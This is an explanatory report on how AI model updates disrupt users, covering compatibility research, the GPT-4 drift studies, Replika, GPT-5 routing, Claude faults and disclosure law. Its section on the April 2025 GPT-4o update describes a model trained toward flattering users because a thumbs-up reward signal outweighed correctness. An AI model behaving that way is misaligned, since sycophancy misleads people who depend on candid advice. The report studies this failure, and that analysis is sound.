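Suppose an AI system advises an insurance clerk on whether to pay each of 100 claims and is right on 80 of them. The clerk has used it for years and knows which 80, so she accepts those recommendations and decides the other 20 correctly herself, which makes all 100 decisions right.

The maker then installs a new adviser that is right on 90 claims, including the 20 that the old one got wrong. But it is wrong on 10 of the 80 that the old one got right, and the clerk keeps working as before.

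| Claims | Old adviser | New adviser | What the clerk does | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | Right | Accepts the advice | 70 |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Accepts the advice | 0 |
| 20 | Wrong | Right | Decides for herself | 20 |

Compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. The adviser's correct answers rose from 80 to 90, while the pair's fell from 100 to 90. The clerk is like the pilot in the state-machine example whose table no longer matched the autopilot's.

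A clerk who had always accepted the adviser's recommendations would have gained from the same update, going from 80 right to 90. The loss falls on the clerk who had learned the old adviser's weaknesses. If she learns the new adviser's weaknesses too, the pair is back at 100 and she has only 10 claims to decide herself instead of 20, so the update is worth having in the end. The loss in the meantime depends on how many bad claims she pays before she notices.

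The score gives all mistakes equal weight, although ten newly wrong answers about small claims matter less than one about a house fire. It also compares two versions without regard to who uses them. If the clerk had never trusted the old adviser on those ten claims, the new errors would not have affected her. Bansal and colleagues account for this by calling an update locally compatible with a user if it brings no new errors in the cases where that user trusts the advice. A developer with millions of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the general score is the practical substitute.

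### Training an update to make fewer new mistakes

Ordinary training does not depend on which answers an earlier version got right. To see how much this matters, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models on three prediction tasks: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. The old model learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. The researchers repeated this 500 times and averaged the results.

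The accuracy column below gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a patient who died) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Type of model | Accuracy, old to new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 72% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 66% |
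| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 76% |

Every new model was better overall than its predecessor but failed on at least 24% of the cases the predecessor had got right. In the worst pair, the figure was 60%. These figures are a poor guide to what a commercial update would do, because the old models were weak to begin with and going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a drastic update. They do show that a rise in accuracy is very weak evidence of compatibility.

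The proposed remedy changes the training itself. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. If that probability is *p*, the loss on the case is −ln *p*. Bansal and colleagues added a second term, which they call dissonance. It equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right, and zero on all the others:

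total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

The developer chooses λ. Suppose λ is 2 and the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25. The loss is 1.39 if the old version also got the case wrong, but three times as much, 4.16, if the old version got it right. Training therefore puts more weight on avoiding new mistakes than on fixing old ones.

With logistic regression, developers could gain a fair amount of compatibility this way with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond that, they lost more accuracy, and a very compatible model was noticeably worse. Two variants that trained the new model to copy the old one's probabilities did less well, since the old model was less accurate. These results all came from simulations, and no users worked with the retrained models.

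Researchers have kept working on training methods that reduce negative flips, as they now often call cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method for models that sort images into categories. It protects the margin by which the model scored the right category above the others, because a small shift can reverse a narrow lead. On two standard image collections, the method reduced negative flips and kept or improved overall accuracy.

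*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates, spanning about two years of releases, in four families of openly available models (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma). In one regression, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 answered the same question incorrectly.

Negative flips, the questions that an old model answered correctly and its replacement gets wrong, are partly those on which the old model was unsure. But this link weakens as tasks get harder, and no other warning sign worked best across every kind of task. A developer therefore can't reliably predict the newly wrong answers and has to find them by testing questions whose answers it already knows. A user who had good reason to rely on a confident answer from the old model has no particular protection against the new one getting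 it wrong.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the best-known comparison of two versions of a commercial chatbot model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which were pinned so that programmers could still access each one separately.

The first version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, as some users had been complaining for weeks.

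Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that the tests had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers tested were prime. The March version tended to answer that a number was prime and the June version that it was not, so the change looked like a collapse in ability. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. These marks help people read the answer in a chat window, but they cause an error when a computer tries to run the whole answer as a program.

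Chen and colleagues then added 500 numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell from 84% to 51%. A score of 51% is about what a model would get by calling nearly every number non-prime, which fits the critics' description of the June version. The fall from 84% is harder to dismiss, and Chen and colleagues traced part of it to the June version being less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked.

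Ability here means what a model can do when asked in the right way, and behaviour means what it does with a particular user's request. The critics were right that the tests mixed up the two. The distinction affects the remedy, because a user can get round changed behaviour by asking differently but can't recover a lost ability that way.

Whether an update changed a model's abilities or only its behaviour matters much less at the moment of surprise. A programmer whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would have found in June that it no longer worked, however good the code was inside the formatting marks the model now put around it. Pilots of the 737-300 had the same trouble with entry formats that differed between software versions. Users who always ask in the same way have learned the old behaviour and have never needed to know what the model could do if asked differently.

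The comparison involved no users, so it can't show how many people the changes disrupted. Programmers who noticed the changes could go back to the March version for a time, but people using the ChatGPT website could not.

### Replika and the companion that changed

Replika is an app in which each user talks to a single AI companion, often for years. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role-play, which had been a selling point of the paid version. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. Many users discovered the change when their companions turned them down. They said their companions had become cold or seemed to be somebody else. In March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

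In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the reaction to the update through users' posts and experiments. Users who felt the companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to value the new one less than the original. In further surveys, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

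People who post about a change online are more upset than those who don't, and some of their anger was surely the usual response to a company withdrawing something its customers paid for. The experiments make it harder to attribute the whole reaction to these two causes.

A compatibility score cannot measure this kind of change, because a question like "how was your day?" has no correct answer. A new version could match the old one on every factual question and still seem like a stranger to its user. Relearning does not help much either. The insurance clerk recovers fully once she knows where the new adviser fails, but a Replika user who understood exactly what Luka had changed had still lost the companion they knew. OpenAI heard the same complaint from many more people when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025.

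### Can users tell whether an update helped?

Bansal's players discovered the update to Marvin when they lost money. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people could judge an update before adopting it. In the study, 280 people trained a simple agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Each person watched the agent, corrected its moves and then received an updated agent, repeating this five times. The researchers told them beforehand that an update could make the agent worse.

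One group only got a notice of each update and had to accept it. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. The first of these watched both agents on the grid where they had just made their corrections, the second on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar grid chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the most revealing grid chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar grid shows whether the agent has stopped making the mistake the user complained about, but not whether it makes new mistakes elsewhere. Boeing similarly checked its fix for the AOA Disagree alert by confirming that the original fault was gone.

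The people who saw the familiar grid also agreed more strongly than the others that the demonstrations had helped them see what their corrections had changed. A developer who asked users which kind of notice they preferred might therefore choose the less useful one.

The researchers could pick the revealing grid because they knew exactly how to score every move. A chatbot developer has no single score for everything people ask. It could still show users the questions on which two versions differ most, but would first have to find those questions.

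Explaining how a system works does not replace such examples, and may do harm. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant designed to occasionally make ungrammatical suggestions. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant. Others watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much. An eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite, so the finding needs to be replicated before it guides how release notes are written.

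### Feedback in the laboratory and outside it

CAJA players learned because they found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. Laboratory studies of trust often give this kind of feedback. In the experiment behind *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), 240 people worked with AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and were told after each recommendation whether it had been correct.

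People who ask a chatbot for advice often never find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes. Participants answered 30 short reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

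When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with the always-right adviser 67% of the time and with the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and participants could not tell a good adviser from a bad one. Even with feedback, they were slow to give up on a bad adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question that they had felt unsure about.

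None of these advisers changed partway through, and real chatbots rarely argue for wrong answers deliberately. But the result limits how far Bansal's experiment applies. The harm he measured falls on users who had learned when to trust the old version, which people can do only where they can check the answers. A programmer can check by running the code, and an accountant perhaps by seeing whether the columns add up. Someone asking about a symptom or a tenancy dispute usually can't check, and is more like the clerk who accepts every recommendation. Such users benefit from a better version at once, but they don't notice when a worse one harms them.

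Being more suspicious after every update would not solve this. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice lowered people's accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% on a set of questions about art, and from 51.0% to 43.9% in a task for dermatology professionals. In the art task, the people who best resisted bad advice tended to do worse when the AI was right, because they rejected good advice as well.

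## AI model updates that surprised users, 2025–2026

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, its default model. By Sunday it had concluded that the new version agreed with people too readily, and on Monday it started bringing the old one back. Over the next twelve months, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reversed several other changes after users complained. The complaints are public, but nearly all the evidence about causes comes from the companies' own reports.

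### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The company explained how it makes them in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts of the April 2025 update. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too much.) Engineers train the model on a broad set of good answers, then give it prompts, score what it writes, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

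The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can press after an answer. An invented example shows how this could lead training to favour flattery. A user describes a rash plan to quit a job. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone. If approval makes up 40% of the total, the candid answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours flattery although nobody set out to reward it.

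OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, including those to memory and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Boeing's redesign of MCAS went wrong in a similar way.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
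| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy |

Testers were uneasy about the update but trial users approved of it, and OpenAI chose to release it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was badly suited to catching the fault because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. It measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it could hardly show that the signal had too much influence.

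OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Most users were not told about the change but noticed it within days, probably because tone affects every answer, unlike a new factual error, which only users who ask about that fact would see.

OpenAI rolled back the update in two steps. Late on Sunday, it added to the model's standing instructions (the system prompt) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Airbus's A320 rollback, by contrast, needed an engineer at each aircraft.

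The documented harm from this GPT-4o update consists of bad answers. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a tester pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* addressed sycophancy after a New York Times article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling". Such cases would be hard to trace to this update, which was in use for less than a week. OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

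The explanation of the cause also comes only from OpenAI. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts or the missing announcement. OpenAI could test its later explanation by retraining the model without the new signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared, but neither account reports such a test.

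### GPT-5 and the missing menu

Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that, by August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Paying users could also choose other models from a menu. On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed the older models for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI models, noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Users who reopened an old GPT-4o conversation found GPT-5 continuing it.

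GPT-5 was a group of models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the technical document that accompanied the release, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length, and a router that sends each request to one of them. The routing depends on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI told workplace users that they no longer needed to choose the right model themselves.

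Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5's router had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some of the first complaints were therefore about the broken router and others about GPT-5 working as intended, and users could not tell which were which. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

Gizmodo's *It took just 24 hours of complaints* described Reddit posts from people whose workflows had broken. Within about a day, Altman said paying users could have GPT-4o back, and on 12 August it returned to the menu for all paying users. He promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

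### Replacing a model and switching between models

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it was a version change, and users got answers from a different model than the one they had learned to use. OpenAI had announced the change, so anyone surprised by a strange answer could find out why.

Routing is closer to an uncommanded mode change, because ChatGPT can, by design, switch models during a conversation without the user asking. In the clearest case, OpenAI wrote on 2 September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September, users reported that this was happening to their messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an unreviewed report by a user, lex-au, claimed that technical data showed messages going to a model that OpenAI had not documented.

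Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing almost immediately. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said that OpenAI was testing it on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's earlier description had covered only moments of acute distress. Subscribers could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and could not easily see when a switch had happened.

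If a user who had chosen GPT-4o mentioned a parent's death while planning a dinner, GPT-5 might answer that message in a different tone, and GPT-4o might then answer the next one, about the menu. A 737's mode display would at least have changed, but ChatGPT did not show the switch, so the user had to suspect one before asking about it.

Javaux's account of how pilots simplify rules fits this case well. The full rule was that the chosen model answers unless the message is sensitive. Most messages are not sensitive, so a user could assume for weeks that the chosen model always answers before that assumption failed. The routing was also a version change, as MCAS had been, because OpenAI had only just added the exception. OpenAI had disclosed more than Boeing did, since it had published a narrower description of the exception 25 days earlier.

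GPT-5's ordinary router can also change without a new version, because OpenAI trains it continuously on data such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. A ChatGPT user who works out which phrases bring up the slower model may find that they no longer work a month later, whereas Javaux could expect most of his rules for the 737's modes to hold on the next flight.

### Who protested, and about what

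Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that carried the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and agreed closely on how to classify them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user who relied on GPT-4o as a creative partner called its removal without notice a huge blow to business.

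Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. In a separate word-matching analysis, 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used words like "forced" or "imposed" also demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the rest. People who write that a company "forced" something on them are already close to talking about rights, so the difference may reflect a style of writing more than a cause of protest.

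Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classifying them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. About 40% of the posts with a clear meaning gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 31% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement, with some posts giving two reasons. Only 2% of the clear posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

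Both studies describe campaigners, who wrote about ten posts each in Wu's collection. The studies show why some people objected, but not how common the objection was among ChatGPT's users. A survey of users in general would be better evidence of that. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises research that comes closer, combining 54,861 posts with seven surveys of 1,452 people. That research found more negative language and more talk of loss after major updates.

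The reaction was strong but apparently milder than the one at Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared Reddit posts about the two events and found that Replika's users expressed more sadness and talked more about having lost the companion entirely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

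How users explained a change also affected how they responded to it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a qualitative study of users' posts, found that many people saw their companion as separate from the company running it. Those who blamed the company tried to rescue a companion they believed was still there behind the restrictions, while those who thought the companion itself had changed tended to grieve.

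OpenAI had wanted part of this change. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some protesters probably missed a quality that OpenAI had meant to weaken. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes that once many users are attached to a model, developers find it hard to change, even for safety reasons.

### The second removal, with notice

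On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that users' feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be half a million people out of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025. The company did not explain how it calculated the share. If it counted all users, the share would have been higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

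This time users had about two weeks' warning, yet Wu's count of daily posts was highest around the retirement, above its August 2025 peak. The warning may still have helped. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which people felt less loss when they knew that a conversation with an AI was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached to it. The number of posts doesn't measure how much loss people felt, and the two weeks also gave an established campaign time to organise.

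*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described how some people tried to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI still offered the model to programmers, but Wu found that the newest pinned version dated from November 2024. Programmers could use the later version from ChatGPT only under a name that did not refer to a fixed copy, and OpenAI withdrew it on 17 February. Users who switched to the pinned version therefore got an older GPT-4o than the one they knew.

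According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March. GPT-5.1 was one of the models it had changed in response to users who liked GPT-4o.

### Three faults in Claude

Some users believe a model has changed when its developer hasn't announced an update. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community about AI companions, found that some members reported that a companion's personality drifted even while the model version stayed the same. Random variation between answers could explain some of these reports, and unannounced changes to instructions or routing could explain others. A developer that receives such complaints has to distinguish between these causes.

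In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
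| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Error in the software that prepares code for Google's AI chips | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Rolled back on 4 and 12 September |

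The last of these came from an attempted repair. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely word was sometimes missing from the list, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect answers. The 2015 fix to the 737 MAX's AOA Disagree alert had a similar side effect.

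The wrong-server fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread work across its servers, the share rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. In an early notice, which Willison (2025) passed on, Anthropic referred to "a small percentage" of requests. That was true for most of the period, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at a constant 0.8%, with each request independent of the last, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of hitting the fault. In practice the faults were clustered, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too.

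Users noticed the faults about three weeks before Anthropic began investigating. The company's own tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic could not have put any of this in release notes, because it did not know that it had changed Claude's behaviour. Pinning a model version would not have helped either, because the faults were in the systems that ran the models. In its postmortem, Anthropic estimates how many requests went wrong but not what harm the bad answers caused. It also says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders cannot check.

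### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 also came from Anthropic. Programmers complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse, and in April the company traced the complaints to three more changes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the date of each change.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
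| Old reasoning cleared from paused sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Reasoning effort sets how long Claude works on a problem before it answers. On the high setting, it sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium. Many seem not to have connected the setting with the worse answers, even though they had received an explanation and could have reversed the change.

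The change to paused sessions contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can check why it made an earlier edit. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to delete the older parts of this record once, when a user came back after more than an hour. The bug deleted them again at every later step. A user who returned from such a break would have found Claude repeating itself and forgetting why it had made its choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

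The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One existed only inside the company. The other, a change to how Claude Code displays its reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic promised afterwards that more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

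The last change was an instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final response. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. It withdrew the instruction at once.

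Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March, but its own use and tests did not initially reproduce the problems, which affected different people at different times. Willison (2026) wrote that two months of complaints were justified, although the fault was in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Users who thought that the model had got worse had noticed a real problem but misidentified its source, like the Lion Air captain who blamed the speed trim system.

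On 23 April Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, but it did not estimate how much working time users had lost or how much faulty code they may have kept. It also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its 4 March change had knowingly traded some quality for speed, so that statement is accurate only if "models" excludes the settings Anthropic chooses for its products. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because users sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples.

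## How developers announce changes, and whether aviation's rules fit, 2025–2026

On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had launched eight weeks earlier, to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Programmers who had named the older model in their software got the newer model's answers without changing anything. Google's release notes announced the switch that day and contained no earlier warning. OpenAI and Anthropic promise programmers more notice. All three companies tell chat app users much less than they tell programmers, and the law seldom requires them to say more.

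### What programmers can count on

Software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and each request names the model to use. Some names refer to a fixed ("pinned") version, while others, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, refer to whichever model the developer currently assigns to them. A pinned version remains available until the developer retires it, and companies differ in how much notice they guarantee. The terms below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

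| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest notice of retirement | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones, sometimes two weeks for previews | 60 days | "Advance notice", with no minimum |
| Requests to a retired model | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| Who tests the replacement | The customer | The customer | The customer |

OpenAI allows itself to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason in its list. Versions that customers had trained further on their own data will stop on the same day.

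Anthropic keeps close to its minimum notice period. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January, 60 days later. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those who use it through a cloud company to look up the date. For newer models, it also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date, usually a year after release.

A failed request is a nuisance, but the programmer finds out at once, as 737-300 pilots did when they saw "Invalid Entry", whereas a rerouted request returns a plausible answer from a model the programmer never chose. Google does not always reroute requests. On its cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *Model versions*.

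Pinning a model version also does not keep the systems around the model fixed. In September 2026, OpenAI found that an image-encoding bug had made two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding images. It fixed the bug three days after the models were released. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists both models and the affected task type, and advises customers who send images to repeat their tests. This notice is better than Anthropic could give during the Claude faults of 2025.

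### What people who use the apps see

App users rarely choose a model version, and one name can cover several. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026. It adjusted the model's style later that month and then changed the model again, keeping the same name both times, as 9to5Mac reported in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here*.

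OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the May change as making answers easier to read, better paced and less full of bullet points. The same update removed canvas, ChatGPT's separate workspace for editing text and code, from the model. Users could learn from the notes why answers looked different, but not whether the model had become worse at any tasks.

Notices from the other two companies read more like advertising. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps introduced two models on 1 September 2026 with a link and one sentence calling them the most advanced in the world for coding and knowledge work. Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* told users they would notice answers that were "more helpful, better formatted and more concise". Google's regular bulletins for app users, such as *Gemini Drop November 2025*, list new features.

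Developers also publish system cards, which can run to many pages but mostly report tests for dangerous abilities and misuse. OpenAI has a Model Spec as well, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In August 2026 it revised what the Spec says about false premises in a user's question. The Spec is useful, but it would not have warned anyone about the flattering GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not intend that behaviour.

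Developers often release a new model to some accounts before others, which limits the damage if it is faulty but means that two people with the same subscription may temporarily have different models. In October 2026, OpenAI warned in its *ChatGPT release notes* that in one set of default presets some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Two colleagues could therefore describe the same preset differently and both be right. The 737-300 pilots had this problem with their three software versions.

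App users also lose old models sooner than programmers do. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its chat app's menu on 15 May 2026 but let programmers use it until the end of November. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT eleven months before the model's API shutdown date.

### What the law requires when a model changes

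California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks. All covered developers can put this information in a system card.

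The Act does not define "substantially modified" or require the report to compare the new version with the old. An update that made a chatbot more flattering might not count as substantial. Even if it did, the developer could comply without mentioning the change.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and supply current information to companies that build the models into their own products. SAS received its information about automatic thrust by a similar route, and its pilots never heard of the feature. The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but it has no general rule that people must be told about a new version.

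The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit, go further on human skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that these systems must allow effective human oversight, and that organisations using them must assign it to people with the necessary competence and training. They add that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. The same gap exists after an update, when an overseer's skills may fit only the previous version.

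US medical-device law is the closest of the three to aviation's system. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. It can then make those changes without seeking approval each time. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that makers tell users on the label that the device has such a plan and that updates may alter its performance, and it asks makers to explain how they will inform users of each change.

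The scheme deals with users at the planning stage, before anyone has a commercial reason to play down a particular update. But it applies only to medical devices and suits products with a narrow job. A company whose software finds tumours in scans can say in advance that it will retrain on images from new scanners and keep detection above a set level, but no equivalent measure covers everything people use a general chatbot for.

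### A statement of differences, and tests of what users expect

Google published something close to an aviation differences table in September 2026, when it replaced a version of its Antigravity agent, a program that writes code and edits files for the user. It compared seven capabilities of the old and new versions side by side. For instance, the old agent edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces a range of lines. Google also told customers who read only the agent's final text that they only needed to update the version name.

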